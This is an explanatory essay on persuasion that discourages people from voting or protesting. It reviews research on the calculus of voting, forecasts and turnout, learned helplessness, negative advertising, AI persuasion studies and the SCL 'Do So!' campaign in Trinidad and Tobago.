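# AI Persuasion Aimed at Discouraging People from Acting

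## What it means to persuade people not to act

Political persuasion can try to change what people prefer or whether they act on their preferences. Suppose a voter plans to vote for candidate A. The campaign for candidate B can send her a message comparing the two candidates' records, in the hope that she switches. It can also send her a message telling her that the queues are long and the result is already settled. If the second message works, she still prefers A on election day but doesn't vote.

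Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) observe in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* that earlier research on persuasion by artificial intelligence (AI) overwhelmingly measured what people think and seldom what they do. The message about queues is an example of demobilization, which means lowering the chance that people take an action they would otherwise have taken, whether or not their opinions change. Its opposite, mobilization, raises the chance that people act on views they already hold. Campaign professionals plan for these separately. *The Machine Works*, an article on how parties buy turnout, describes a consultancy's advice to Mexico's PRI party to mobilize its strongholds, generate abstention where the opposition dominates, and persuade the waverers.

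Voter suppression covers more than persuading people not to vote. *Targeted digital voter suppression efforts likely decrease voter turnout* (Kim, Dahlke and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a strategy that "demobilizes, discourages, or prevents" particular groups from voting, and its historical examples include violence, voter ID laws, and flyers with the wrong polling date. An ID law or a blocked road can stop people who still want to vote, whereas a discouraging message has to affect what they believe or decide. Threats are a borderline case, since they are messages that work by warning of an obstruction that may never come. The difference matters for oversight. In a media brief on their study, Kim and colleagues argue that US election law mostly addresses visible barriers, such as trouble at registration or open intimidation, and is poorly suited to advertisements that only selected people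 receive.

An honest argument for abstaining can lower turnout too. A citizen who thinks a referendum is a sham may say so under her own name and urge a boycott, and her listeners can weigh her reasons and reject them. If they stay home because of her, she has demobilized them without deceiving or frightening them, or hiding who is speaking and why. Demobilization refers only to the effect, so whether someone did wrong in causing it has to be judged separately.

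### The calculus of voting

The usual model of the decision to vote comes from the political scientists William Riker and Peter Ordeshook, who published "A Theory of the Calculus of Voting" in 1968. They wrote the net reward of voting, R, as

R = pB − C + D

Here p is the probability that one vote decides the election, and B is how much better off the voter would be if her side won. C is the time, travel and trouble of voting. D is what she gets from voting itself, whoever wins, chiefly the satisfaction of doing a citizen's duty. She votes if R is above zero. She acts on her own estimates, so her decision depends on what she believes p is.

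In a large electorate the true p is very small. *Voting as a Rational Choice* (Edlin, Gelman and Kaplan, 2007) gives the example of a close election with one million voters, in which each candidate expects between 47% and 53% of the vote. Either candidate could then win by up to 60,000 votes, so there are about 120,000 possible margins. If all of them are equally likely, the chance that a single vote decides the result is about 1 in 120,000. If victory is worth $10,000 to a voter, pB is about 8 cents.

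Election records show odds of the same order. Mulligan and Hunter (2003), in *The Empirical Frequency of a Pivotal Vote*, found that one in every 89,000 votes in US congressional elections went to a candidate who tied or won by a single vote. In state legislative elections it was one in 15,000. The odds are far longer in presidential elections. A week before the 2008 election, Gelman, Silver and Edlin (2009), in *What is the probability your vote will make a difference?*, put the average American's chance of deciding it at 1 in 60 million, and at about 1 in 10 million in the states where a vote counted most. *A new argument for estimating the probability that your vote will be decisive* (2024), posted by Andrew Gelman, gives a short proof by the philosopher Toby Ord that the chance of casting the deciding vote cannot be much lower than one divided by the number of voters, provided the forecast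 of the vote share has a single peak and the election is not a foregone conclusion. A persuader can therefore truthfully tell people that one vote is unlikely to decide a contested election, but not that it cannot.

Invented figures for the other terms show which terms determine whether our voter goes to the polls. If the time voting takes is worth $15 to her, her sense of duty is worth $20, and pB is 8 cents, then R is $5.08. Persuading her that her vote has no chance of deciding anything lowers R only to $5.00, so she still votes. Persuading her instead that the queue will take another half-hour, worth $7.50, lowers R to −$2.42, and she stays home. Halving her sense of duty would also keep her home.

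Edlin and colleagues object to the assumption in this reasoning that B covers only the voter's own gain, since many people vote for what they think is good for the country. Suppose the million voters live in a population of three million, and our voter believes that her candidate would make each person $10 better off. The total benefit is $30 million, and a 1 in 120,000 chance of bringing it about is worth $250. Even if she gives other people's welfare only a tenth of the weight of her own, pB is $25, which exceeds the $15 cost of voting even without a sense of duty. pB stays about the same in larger electorates because the number of people who benefit grows as p shrinks. A message about influence can change this voter's decision, because halving her estimate of p would lower pB to $12.50, less than the cost of voting.

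Researchers disagree about how many voters resemble her. Edlin and colleagues argue that duty and the pleasure of voting cannot explain why turnout varies between elections, but that concern for others, multiplied by p, can. Critics also complain that the duty term, D, makes the model circular because it was added to make voting rational. Looking back at *A Theory of the Calculus of Voting*, Ordeshook (2006) replied that nobody calls it a tautology to say that someone went to a restaurant because they were hungry. He added that he and Riker had first set out to show that people respond to how competitive an election is, and admitted that their data on this were weak. The dispute matters for discouragement because voters moved by duty and voters moved by the public good are vulnerable to different messages.

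Futility messages, which tell people that acting will make no difference, lower the p they perceive. One possible explanation is learned helplessness, the passivity that can follow events beyond one's control. Claims that the candidates are equally bad shrink B. Warnings of queues, paperwork or punishment raise C, whether or not they are accurate, and so does anything that leaves people too tired or distracted to bother. Calls for a boycott, such as those in some of the 2016 US suppression ads, target D and may even make it negative, so that a conscientious citizen feels she does her duty by staying away. False instructions about the date or place of voting need not change any of the four terms. The voter's R stays positive and she tries to vote, but she goes on the wrong day or to the wrong place.

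### Two votes or one

Converting an opponent's voter shifts the margin by two votes, because the opponent loses one and the campaign gains one, while persuading that voter to stay home shifts it by only one. In an election split 500,000 to 500,000, converting 1% of the other side, or 5,000 people, makes the count 505,000 to 495,000, a margin of 10,000. Keeping those 5,000 people at home makes it 500,000 to 495,000, a margin of 5,000. Discouragement therefore shifts the margin more only if it succeeds more than twice as often per person reached or per dollar spent.

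*Varieties of Clientelism* (Gans-Morse, Mazzuca and Nichter, 2014) applies this reasoning to political machines, parties that hand out money or goods in return for electoral support. In its worked example, a machine with $100 to spend can buy one opposing voter's vote for $40, which is $20 per net vote, or pay another $30 to abstain, which is $30 per net vote. Buying the vote is the better bargain, but the machine should first pay a third opposing voter $10 to stay at home. Machines usually do best with a mixture that depends on the rules. The model predicts that greater ballot secrecy will push machines towards buying abstention, because a party can watch who enters a polling station even when it cannot see how they vote.

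Converting voters is very hard in US general elections. In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, Kalla and Broockman (2017) combined 49 field experiments and concluded that the best estimate of the effect of campaign contact and advertising on candidate choice is zero. Converting a voter counts twice as much as discouraging one, but if campaigns convert no one, even a slight discouraging effect would matter more in such elections. Their brief for practitioners, *What Election Campaigns Need to Learn to Persuade Voters About Candidates*, notes that campaigns change minds more readily in primaries and ballot measures, where no party label guides the choice. It also describes a labour group in one state that used early experiments to find persuadable voters. In the presidential race, the group gained 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations than it would have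 by targeting voters using polls and intuition.

However, discouraging people is not necessarily easy just because converting them is hard. University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Digital vote suppression efforts are targeting marginalized groups, report warns* quotes Young Mie Kim, lead author of the 2026 suppression study, as saying that "it's easy to suppress turnout if you target people who are marginalized". Kim's remark is an informed judgement about relative ease, given without a measured rate for either tactic.

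Kim's condition about targeting matters because a discouraging message may keep the sender's own supporters at home, while a message meant to convert people does no harm when it reaches them. If 70% of the audience are opponents and the message discourages everyone equally, every 100 people who stay at home improve the sender's margin by only 40 votes. Discouragement then has to be 3.5 times as easy as conversion to break even, or six times as easy if 60% are opponents. If the audience is evenly split, no success rate is high enough. This is why the ability to choose who sees a message matters so much to anyone who wants to lower turnout, and why Kim and colleagues speak of "asymmetric demobilization" when some kinds of voters get the discouraging ads and others do not.

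### Measuring what people think and what they do

An attitude outcome is a measured change in what people say they think or prefer, while a behavioural outcome is a measured change in what they do. Hackenburg and colleagues recorded both for the same people. Participants in Britain talked with an AI model that tried to get them to sign a real petition. They rated their support on a seven-point scale before and after the conversation, and could then sign on a separate website with their name and email address. Only those who finished the process counted as having signed. Some versions of the AI moved attitudes more than others, but the researchers found no correlation across versions between the effect on support and the effect on signing. The AI shifted attitudes mostly among people who did not yet support the petition, and increased signing mostly among people who already supported it.

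Other recent work has begun to measure both attitudes and behavior. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compares AI with professional political canvassers on attitude change in one study and on gifts of real money to charity in another. The choice of outcome determines whether a study can detect demobilization. The voter with the long queue, for example, would have named candidate A both before and after the message, so a survey of her preference would have recorded no effect.

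Researchers usually state effects on behaviour in percentage points (pp). If 60% of one group votes and 58% of another, the difference is 2 pp, although 58 is 3.3% less than 60. A "2% drop" from 60% could therefore mean a fall to 58% (2 pp) or to 58.8% (2% of 60). In the larger of the two studies in the petition experiment, a conversation with the AI raised the share of people who signed by 19.7 pp, or about 20 extra signatures for every 100 people.

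Whether a study can show that a message changed people's behavior depends on how they came to receive it. In a randomized experiment, chance decides who gets the message, so the people who get it and those who don't are alike on average beforehand, and a later difference too large to be luck is caused by the message. In an observational study, the researcher records what happened without controlling it. Kim and colleagues used an app to log the ads that thousands of Americans saw in the six weeks before the 2016 election, then checked official records to see who had voted. The records were more reliable than surveys, since people overstate how often they vote. But the advertisers had chosen who would see the ads, and if they chose people who were already less likely to vote, those people would have voted less even if none of them had read the ads.

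The standard remedy is to compare exposed people with unexposed people who resemble them, and Kim and colleagues balanced their two groups on 35 characteristics. But *Comparing Experimental and Matching Methods Using a Large-Scale Voter Mobilization Experiment* (Arceneaux, Gerber and Green, 2006) showed that this matching can fail. It analysed a randomized trial of get-out-the-vote phone calls twice, once as an experiment and once by matching similar people and ignoring the randomization. The experimental analysis showed no rise in turnout from the calls, while matching showed a large one, because people who pick up the phone and listen differ from those who do not in ways the records don't capture.

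### Protests, petitions and union votes

The same four terms describe other collective acts, but their sizes differ. A protester may face arrest or lose a day's pay, so C can be high, and D includes loyalty to friends who are going. For a petition, C is only a minute or two of time. In a union vote, p can be large. By the formula that Edlin and colleagues use, one vote in a close ballot of 100 workers has about a 1 in 12 chance of deciding the result, and B may be a matter of wages. The claim that individual votes cannot matter is much less plausible to those workers than to a national electorate, and a message about C, such as a hint that the workplace may close, has more potential to discourage them.

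In an ordinary two-sided vote, persuading a supporter to switch sides changes the margin by two votes, while persuading her to stay at home changes it by one. That two-to-one advantage disappears with a petition, which loses one signature whether a supporter changes her mind or never gets round to signing. The same applies to the size of a crowd at a march. The advantage also disappears in any ballot that requires a majority of everyone eligible, because an abstention there counts the same as a vote against.

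## Messages that say action is pointless

A futility message can lower two beliefs. One is p, the voter's estimate of the chance that her own vote decides the result. The other is political efficacy, which has an internal side, her belief that she can take part in politics competently, and an external side, her belief that the political system responds to people like her. If she hears that candidate A leads by 20 points, p falls almost to zero, but she may still think that elections work. If she hears instead that officials ignore the public whoever wins, her external efficacy falls, but she may still believe that the race is close. In the calculus of voting, this fall in external efficacy lowers B, the benefit she expects if her side wins.

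Psychologists who study climate action make a similar distinction between self-efficacy, the belief that one can do something, and response efficacy, the belief that doing it will have an effect. *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change* (Sinclair, Cosme and colleagues, 2025) notes that people who worry about the climate may do nothing because they believe their actions don't matter. A persuader can try to keep such people inactive by agreeing with them, both that climate change is worrying and that their actions don't matter.

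### Telling voters how close the race is

If turnout depends on how likely people think they are to cast the deciding vote, people who learn that a race is close should vote more, and people who learn that it is lopsided should vote less. Gerber, Hoffman and colleagues (2020) tested this in *One in a Million*, a field experiment that showed voters polls indicating either a close race or a comfortable lead. Voters adjusted their expectations to fit the polls, though they overestimated the chance of a very close result throughout, but their turnout did not change. A much larger experiment during the 2014 elections for state governors also found little relationship between the polls people received and whether they voted. Gerber and colleagues caution that the strength of this evidence depends on how much the polls changed beliefs, which they partly had to assume.

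Biggers, Hendry and Huber reached the conclusion stated in the title of their paper, *Messages Designed to Increase Perceived Electoral Closeness Increase Turnout*. They object that some earlier experiments compared a message about closeness with a message about something else, so the wording of the encouragement could have hidden or mimicked an effect of believing the race was close. The means of delivery may also matter. *Projecting Confidence* (Westwood, Messing and Lelkes, 2020) reports, in its review of earlier work, that polls showing a tighter race raised turnout among people reached by telephone, while postcards, which recipients may not have read, had no detectable effect.

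The effect was larger where voters knew something close to the actual result. Some French overseas territories used to vote after exit polls were released, and a study that used a change in the voting rules estimated that this reduced turnout by 12 percentage points. A persuader writing a week before polling day can offer only a forecast.

Westwood and colleagues ran experiments on how people interpret election forecasts. Forecasters can present the same polls as an expected share of the vote or as a chance of winning, and the chance of winning is usually much further from 50%. In a survey of 4,151 Americans about an imaginary Senate race, people who read that their preferred candidate was expected to get 55% of the vote predicted a share of 56.5%. People who read the equivalent chance of winning, 87%, predicted a share of 64.6%. Some confused the two numbers. Among those who saw only the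 chance of winning, 8.6% gave a vote share within one point of it.

To see whether such impressions affect behavior, the researchers had 1,171 people play a voting game for money. In each of five rounds, a player was on one of two teams, saw a randomly drawn forecast of the odds of winning and the vote share, and could pay $1 to vote. She gained $2 if her team won and lost $2 if it lost. Compared with even odds, odds that were 20 points more lopsided lowered voting by 3.4 percentage points, and odds 40 points more lopsided lowered it by 6.9 percentage points. The forecast vote share had no detectable effect, although the researchers estimated that effect much less precisely.

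Winning instead of losing was worth $4, so paying $1 to vote made sense only for a player who thought she had more than a 1 in 4 chance of casting the deciding vote. Far more people voted than would be expected if players followed that rule. In follow-up games, the researchers told players that their group had anywhere from about 32 to about 512 members. Group size made no difference, although the chance of casting the deciding vote is far smaller in a large group, so the players were not calculating that chance. Westwood and colleagues conclude that people have a rough sense of whether their vote could plausibly matter, and respond to that. A futility message can therefore work without mentioning odds if it makes the contest seem settled. The researchers found no sign that it mattered which team was ahead, so a supporter of candidate A might also stay at home because she believes A has already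 won.

The forecaster Nate Silver objected that people in the survey had been underconfident, which would contradict the argument that probabilistic forecasts depress turnout. Gelman (2020), in *So what about that claim that probabilistic election forecasts depress voter turnout*, wrote that he couldn't find the evidence of underconfidence. One measure does show it, since people who saw an 87% chance of winning estimated the chance at about 70%. But they also expected a landslide, and someone who expects a landslide has little reason to vote even if she is unsure who will win.

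Oleg Urminsky, who had studied the same question with Lucy Shen, objected that the two kinds of forecast leave people with similar impressions when a race is very close. Those impressions differ most when one side is far ahead, and then an enormous number of people would have to abstain to change the winner. Urminsky and Shen also found no significant effect on voting intentions among 854 people. A member of Westwood's team replied that they had built a game in which voting cost money because about 93% of their own survey respondents had said they would vote whatever they saw, which left almost no room for an effect. Gelman concluded that he did not know whether forecasts could swing an election.

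Players in the game saw a clear forecast and made an immediate decision, but they didn't cast a real ballot. Gerber's experiments involved real voting, though they probably changed people's beliefs less. Together, the studies suggest that a single poll or leaflet about the state of the race has little effect on turnout, while a strong impression that the result is already decided may lower it by a few percentage points.

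### Learned helplessness

Commentators on discouraged electorates often use a stronger term, learned helplessness, which comes from experiments on dogs. In *Failure to Escape Traumatic Shock*, Seligman and Maier (1967) divided 24 dogs into three groups of eight. They strapped the first group into harnesses and gave each dog 64 electric shocks, which it could end by pressing a panel with its head. Dogs in the second, "yoked" group received 64 shocks of matching length, but pressing the panel did nothing, so the two groups differed only in whether they could control the shocks. The third group received no shocks at this stage.

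A day later the researchers put each dog in a box divided by a barrier. The lights dimmed ten seconds before a shock came through the floor, and the dog could avoid or escape the shock by jumping over the barrier. Six of the eight yoked dogs failed to escape on at least nine of ten trials. Only one of the dogs with no earlier shocks failed that often, and none of the dogs that had controlled their earlier shocks did. The researchers retested the six yoked dogs a week later, and five failed on every trial.

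Seligman and Maier inferred that the yoked dogs had learned that shocks ended regardless of what they did, and had therefore lost the incentive to try. In a second experiment, dogs that had first learned to escape in the box kept escaping after a session of inescapable shocks in the harness.

In 2016 Maier and Seligman reversed this explanation. *From helplessness to controllability* (Baratta, Seligman and Maier, 2023) sets out the evidence, most of it from rats. Prolonged shock strongly activates serotonin-producing cells in a part of the brainstem called the dorsal raphe nucleus, which produces passivity and heightened fear. Disabling those cells prevents the passivity, and activating them with drugs produces it without any shock. Passivity is thus the default response to prolonged distress, and animals have to learn that they have control. When an animal's own action ends the shock, circuits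 in the prefrontal cortex detect this and inhibit the brainstem cells. That learning also protects the animal against the effects of later shocks. The new account also helps explain why the passivity usually wore off within two or three days, which would be oddly soon if the animals had learned that their actions were useless.

The revision weakens the analogy with political messages. In the 1967 account, the damage came from learning that nothing one does makes any difference, and a persuader could in principle convey that idea in a sentence. In the revised account, it comes from prolonged distress that the animal has not learned to control, and a written message does not cause that kind of distress.

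Hiroto's *Locus of Control and Learned Helplessness* (1974) came close to testing the effect of words separately from the effect of experience. Hiroto exposed a third of his 96 students to 30 bursts of loud noise that they could not stop. Another third could stop the noise with a button, and the rest went straight to the next stage. In that stage, a warning light came on for five seconds before each burst, and students could prevent the noise or cut it short by sliding a knob to the correct side. Students who had earlier heard noise they could not stop failed to stop it on more than half of the 18 trials, compared with 13% and 11% in the other two groups.

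Hiroto had also told half of the students that success at the knob depended on their skill, and the other half that it was a guessing game whose solution he controlled. Students given the discouraging guessing-game instructions prevented the noise 3.2 times on average, compared with 6.1 times for those told it was a matter of skill. But the two groups did not differ in how often they failed to stop the noise once it had started.

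This experiment was one session with students Hiroto chose for their extreme scores on a personality scale, so it can't settle how words affect voters. Voting resembles preventing the noise more than stopping it, because voters act in advance and feel no relief when they cast their ballots. The experiment therefore suggests investigating whether a futility message might weaken that kind of effort without making anyone helpless.

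In discussions of politics, "learned helplessness" usually means resignation or cynicism. In the laboratory, researchers identify it by comparing subjects who can control a bad experience with subjects who have the same experience but can't control it. A survey that finds resigned people vote less does not show this effect. Those people may never have been interested in politics, or may have judged their prospects correctly.

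### When a movement keeps losing

Repeated defeat is a closer political parallel to the yoked dogs' experience than a message about defeat is. For protesters, the relevant belief is usually group efficacy, the belief that people acting together can change the situation. *Repeated and incontrovertible collective action failure leads to protester disengagement and radicalisation* (Thomas, Ye and colleagues, 2024) lists it among the motives that hundreds of studies have linked to collective action, along with moral conviction, a sense of injustice and identification with a group. A marcher may know that one more person in the crowd makes no difference and still expect the crowd to win. To discourage her, a message has to persuade her that the movement will fail, since she already knows that she personally has no influence.

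Telling people that action is pointless can have more than one effect. Thomas and colleagues draw on nine experiments, with 1,663 participants, on movements about the environment, immigration, abortion and same-sex marriage. Participants imagined taking part in either conventional action, such as a petition or peaceful march, or radical action, such as sabotage or civil disobedience. They then learned that their movement had succeeded or failed. Failure made people more likely to stop identifying with the movement, but also more likely to endorse radical tactics. People whose conventional tactics had failed were also more inclined to try something different.

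Thomas and colleagues used these results to simulate 1,000 protesters on a computer. All of them began with conventional protest and went through 10,000 rounds of success or failure. When the authorities signalled failure 80% of the time and protesters seldom reinterpreted failure as partial success, 79% ended up inactive but inclined towards radical tactics if they acted again, and 14% were still protesting conventionally. When the authorities signalled failure only 20% of the time and protesters readily reinterpreted it as partial success, 48% ended up inactive with a preference for conventional tactics, and most of the others were still active.

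The simulation only shows what follows from its rules, which came from people imagining protests they had not attended. It leaves out police, rival movements and any downside to taking part. Even so, its combination of inactivity and radicalization suggests that counting marchers can miss part of a message's effect. Someone who spreads despair to keep people from protesting could reduce turnout while making those who stay home more willing to break the law.

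The simulated protesters also kept going despite frequent failure if they could reinterpret it, for example by deciding that a campaign that changed no policy had at least built an organization. A claim that protest has achieved nothing is therefore likely to be most effective on people who hear no other account of the same events.

### Gloom, sharing and planting trees

The best evidence that one message can push two actions in opposite directions comes from an experiment on climate change. In *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024) assigned 59,440 people in 63 countries to one of 11 interventions or to a control group that read a literary passage. One intervention aimed to arouse negative emotions about climate change. The researchers then measured belief in climate change, support for climate policies, willingness to share a climate fact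 on social media, and effort on a dull task. Participants could search up to eight pages of numbers for particular combinations, and the researchers paid to have a tree planted for each page completed.

The negative-emotion message increased willingness to share by 12.1%, more than any other intervention, but it appeared to reduce the number of pages people completed on the tree task. Three other interventions also seemed to reduce that number, and no intervention beat the control group. One of the three, which asked people to write a letter to a member of a future generation, had produced the largest rise in support for climate policy.

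Tiredness may explain part of the drop in tree planting. The interventions that reduced planting also took the longest, and people who have already spent several minutes on a survey may not want to spend more on rows of digits. In an exploratory analysis that adjusted for time, Vlasceanu and colleagues found that some of the negative effects remained and that five other interventions increased planting. The gloomy message was also meant to evoke distress about the climate, and it did not say that effort was useless. The experiment therefore can't show that despair stopped people from acting.

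These results show that measuring a single outcome can mislead. The gloomy message would have looked like the most successful of the 11 if only sharing had been recorded, and like a failure if only trees had been. A message that makes people more willing to share it but less willing to work might also spread through the people it discourages, though this is conjecture.

The trade-off may be avoidable. Sinclair and colleagues tested 17 other strategies on 7,624 Americans and report that some encouraged both sharing and climate action without backfiring. However, they measured action by what people said they intended to do, while the 63-country study found its losses on the effortful task.

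### When the odds really are low

Some claims that action is pointless are true. One vote almost never decides a national election, many petitions change nothing, and telling people so may help them. But a chatbot that tells a voter her vote might not matter can be right about the odds and still leave her with the unsupported conclusion that voting is pointless. Her sense of duty or concern for other people can still make it worthwhile.

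The sender of a mass message also faces different odds from each recipient. In the election with one million voters described earlier, a single vote has about a 1 in 120,000 chance of deciding the result. If a campaign tells 100,000 of its opponent's supporters that their votes will make no difference, and 1% of them stay at home, the opponent loses 1,000 votes. That changes the winner if the opponent would otherwise have won by fewer than 1,000 votes, a chance of about 1 in 120. The message is nearly true of each recipient's own vote, but the campaign paid for it because the missing votes together might matter.

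The format of a forecast can mislead people even if every statement in it is true. Gelman gives the example of a candidate at 52% in the polls with a standard error of 2 points, which a journalist can correctly report as a statistical tie or as an 84% chance of winning. A speaker would choose the 84% to make the candidate's supporters relax, or the tie to get them to vote. Urminsky points out that reporting a tie is misleading too, because people who see only the margin underestimate the leader's chances. An honest speaker would give both figures and explain how they fit together, but that doesn't fully solve the problem. In the survey by Westwood and colleagues, people who saw both still expected too large a win.

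How the speaker uses the low odds also matters. Sinclair and colleagues note that people tend to favor recycling, which does little for the climate, over flying less, which does more. Telling people that recycling has a small effect lowers their opinion of one action and gives them a reason to take up another. An organizer does the same when she tells her members that the petition has failed and that the council votes on Thursday. A manipulative speaker would also report the failed petition, but would leave out the vote and tell the members that nobody in power will ever listen to them.

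## Messages that say the choices are equally bad or that abstaining is right

A voter can believe that her vote counts and still see no reason to cast it. She may think the candidates are equally bad, which lowers B in the calculus of voting, or that abstaining is right, which lowers D or makes it negative.

B depends on the gap between her ratings of the two candidates, not on how much she likes either. Suppose she rates her preferred candidate 8 out of 10 and the opponent 3, a gap of five points. An attack that lowers her candidate's rating by two points narrows her gap to three, but it widens the gap for the opponent's supporters and gives them more reason to vote. If both campaigns attack and each candidate loses two points, her gap is still five. Disgust with both sides therefore lowers B only if it convinces her that the two would govern alike. Otherwise it can discourage her from voting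 only by lowering D, for example by making her ashamed to vote for either.

A claim that the candidates are the same has little effect on someone who votes out of duty, but it can keep the public-spirited voter described earlier at home by lowering the benefit she expects from her candidate's victory. Halving that benefit has the same effect on her decision as halving her estimate of p.

### The dispute over attack ads

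Most research on disgust concerns negative advertising. In *Does Attack Advertising Demobilize the Electorate?* (1994), Ansolabehere, Iyengar and colleagues showed people a news broadcast containing a political ad, varying the ad's tone but keeping its sound and pictures otherwise the same. Negative ads lowered people's intention to vote by 5% and weakened their sense of political efficacy. Turnout in the 1992 US Senate elections showed a similar pattern. In *Going Negative* (1995), Ansolabehere and Iyengar argued that political advertising keeps party loyalists voting while it drives independents into apathy. They also believed that campaigns deliberately used attack ads to produce this effect.

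Other researchers soon disagreed. In *Negative Campaign Advertising*, Wattenberg and Brians (1999) found in national survey data that people who remembered negative presidential ads were more likely to vote. But people who follow politics closely are probably more likely both to remember an ad and to vote, so this doesn't show that the ads increased turnout. The original team went back to the aggregate data that same year and reported that it confirmed their finding. FORRT's database of replications records this as a success in its entry *Does Attack Advertising Demobilize the Electorate?* In *"Targeted" Advertising and Voter Turnout*, Clinton and Lapinski (2004) avoided relying on people's memory of ads by running an experiment with over 10,200 eligible voters during the 2000 presidential election. They found no short-term fall in turnout from negative ads and little sign of a rise.

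*The Effects of Negative Political Campaigns* (Lau, Sigelman and Rovner, 2007) combined 57 tests, available by 2006, of whether negative campaigning lowers turnout. The average effect was −0.07 standard deviations, or +0.02 after giving larger studies more weight and correcting for measurement error. Neither figure was distinguishable from zero. Where 60% of people vote, these averages would correspond to a fall of about 3.4 percentage points and a rise of about 1 point, though the conversion is rough because many of the studies were not simple comparisons of two groups.

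Part of the disagreement comes from what researchers measured. The 21 tests of intended turnout averaged −0.08 before adjustment and −0.02 after it, while the 36 tests of actual turnout averaged −0.01 before and +0.03 after. The last figure was statistically significant, but Lau and colleagues considered it too small to matter in practice. The 1990s experiments recorded intentions, and someone who has just watched an unpleasant ad may say she won't vote but still do so weeks later.

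Attack ads also tend to hurt the attacker. Lau and colleagues found that the ads lowered liking for the target by 0.14 standard deviations and liking for the attacker by 0.21, and the few studies that measured both found no reliable net advantage for either candidate. The ads also slightly but consistently lowered political efficacy, by 0.04 standard deviations, and trust in government, by 0.07. Newspapers suggested a much clearer effect on turnout. Of 186 articles from 2000 to 2005 that linked negative advertising to turnout, 65% concluded that it depresses voting and 6% that it might increase it.

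An average effect near zero can hide opposing effects that cancel out. The journalist Steven Pearlstein suspected that attack ads keep moderates at home and bring out people at the extremes, which would change who votes but not how many. The Monkey Cage's *Is Negative Campaigning Demobilizing the Middle?* (2012) quoted Lau and colleagues in response. They had found some evidence that negative campaigns stimulate partisans and put off independents, but from too few studies to be sure.

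### Losing faith in one's own candidate

Lau and colleagues attributed the significant results in both directions to chance variation around a true effect of zero. Krupnikov (2011), in *When Does Negativity Demobilize?*, argued instead that researchers had ignored when people saw the ads. A voter first chooses a candidate and then has to decide whether to vote. Before she has chosen, an attack can help her tell the candidates apart. It may also signal that the election matters, according to the more optimistic studies described in Political Science Now's *Do Nasty Campaigns Mobilize*. After she has chosen, an attack on her own candidate makes her doubt her choice, and she may respond by not voting.

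On this account, negative ads demobilize only voters who have already chosen a candidate, and only when the ads attack that candidate. A study that averages over a whole campaign would mix these cases with others in which the ads have no effect or increase turnout. A condition proposed after the fact can be made to fit almost any scattered results, so it matters that Krupnikov supported the argument with two independent tests. In a follow-up, *How Negativity Can Increase and Decrease Voter Turnout* (2014), Krupnikov used a single dataset to show that exposure to negative ads could mobilize people at one time and demobilize them at another.

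Krupnikov's voter is disappointed with her own side but doesn't have to think the candidates are equally bad. If her rating of her preferred candidate falls from 8 to 5 while the opponent stays at 3, she still prefers the same candidate but has less reason to vote. Campaigns can therefore use disappointment to discourage voting among people who would never switch parties. In 2006 a Washington Post columnist, quoted by Lau and colleagues, wrote that Democrats hoped constant talk of scandal and the Iraq war would persuade conservatives to stay at home. Honest reporting of a real scandal can have the same effect, but it also leaves voters better informed.

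### Staying away as protest or loyalty

A message that presents abstention as protest changes what voters think duty requires, not what they think of the candidates. Suppose the voter whose sense of duty was worth $20 and whose time was worth $15 comes to feel that voting would betray her community, and that this would be as bad as losing $5. D is then −$5, and R falls from $5.08 to −$19.92. Even if a free ride and an empty polling station cut her cost of voting to zero, R would be −$4.92 and she would still abstain. Reforms that make voting easier can therefore offset a warning about queues, but not a moral objection to voting.

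Such an appeal needs a speaker whom the group accepts as its own, and an outsider can try to build that acceptance first. Kim (2018), in *Beware*, found that Russian-run Facebook groups promoted Black identity and culture with harmless posts before targeting the same audiences with suppression messages, including the 2016 "Boycott the election" ads.

### The "Do So!" campaign

The most famous claim that a campaign made abstention fashionable concerns Trinidad and Tobago, where the People's National Movement (PNM) draws mainly Afro-Trinidadian voters and the United National Congress (UNC) mainly Indo-Trinidadian voters. In March 2010, 81-year-old Percy Villafana crossed his arms and refused to let the PNM prime minister, Patrick Manning, into his yard to canvass. Within weeks, posters across the country showed two crossed arms and the words "Do so!" A coalition led by the UNC won the general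 election on 24 May.

In 2019 the Netflix documentary *The Great Hack* played a recording of a sales presentation by Cambridge Analytica, the firm known for using people's Facebook data without their consent. Its parent company, SCL, had worked on the 2010 election campaign in Trinidad and Tobago. According to Global Voices, the speaker said the aim was to "increase apathy" among young Black voters, who would see not voting as resistance to politics itself. *Ex-FIFA Executive Jack Warner Financed "Election Engineering" Campaign in Trinidad* (Delić and Bassant) identifies the speaker as Alexander Nix, who ran SCL's election work. Nix said that young Indo-Trinidadians would vote because their parents told them to, whereas "all the Afro-Caribbean kids wouldn't vote". The firm also boasted on its website that it had influenced the result.

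Documents support part of the story. Delić and Bassant obtained emails about payments of $62,000 to SCL and $15,000 for a "Do So" licence fee, and a list of marginal constituencies for SCL to concentrate on. A polling report that SCL wrote for the UNC described the campaign as focused on Afro-Trinidadian voters. A former SCL employee said in a document given to the FBI that Jack Warner, a UNC politician and football executive, had paid for the campaign. Delić and Bassant add that Warner had repeatedly denied involvement to the local press. Trinidad and Tobago Newsday's *CA predecessor helped Caribbean politicians win or lose for 20 years* reports that a UNC member of parliament denied that anyone in the party had a contract with the company, but that one of the UNC's coalition partners had admitted some engagement with SCL.

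Sven Hughes, SCL's former head of elections, disputes Nix's account of the campaign's purpose. He told Delić and Bassant that he devised the campaign without Nix, did not target voters by race, and wanted people to feel able to stand up to Manning. The polling report contradicts his claim about race but doesn't settle the purpose, since a campaign aimed at Afro-Trinidadians might have been meant to win their votes or to keep them from voting.

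Accounts of the public campaign fit Hughes's version of its purpose better. Three weeks before the election, *Voting with 'the Villafana' in the 2010 Trinidad and Tobago General Election* (Hosein, 2010) described rally crowds crossing their arms against Manning and compared the slogan to Barack Obama's "Yes We Can". *Percy Villafana's Do So an iconic 2010 election protest*, in the Trinidad and Tobago Guardian, recalls that Villafana himself told an opposition rally to "vote, vote, vote" for the UNC. The PNM tried to take over the slogan with a picture of a handshake. Young people who saw only the graffiti may have understood it differently, but a slogan that the opposition used at its rallies was a confusing way to tell people to reject all parties.

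National turnout rose from 66.03% in 2007 to 69.88% in 2010, the highest of the seven general elections from 2000 to 2020, according to IFES, an organization that compiles election results. That doesn't refute Nix's claim, which was about one group. If young Afro-Trinidadians made up a tenth of the electorate and their turnout fell by 10 points, national turnout would fall by 1 point, and an increase among other voters could easily hide that.

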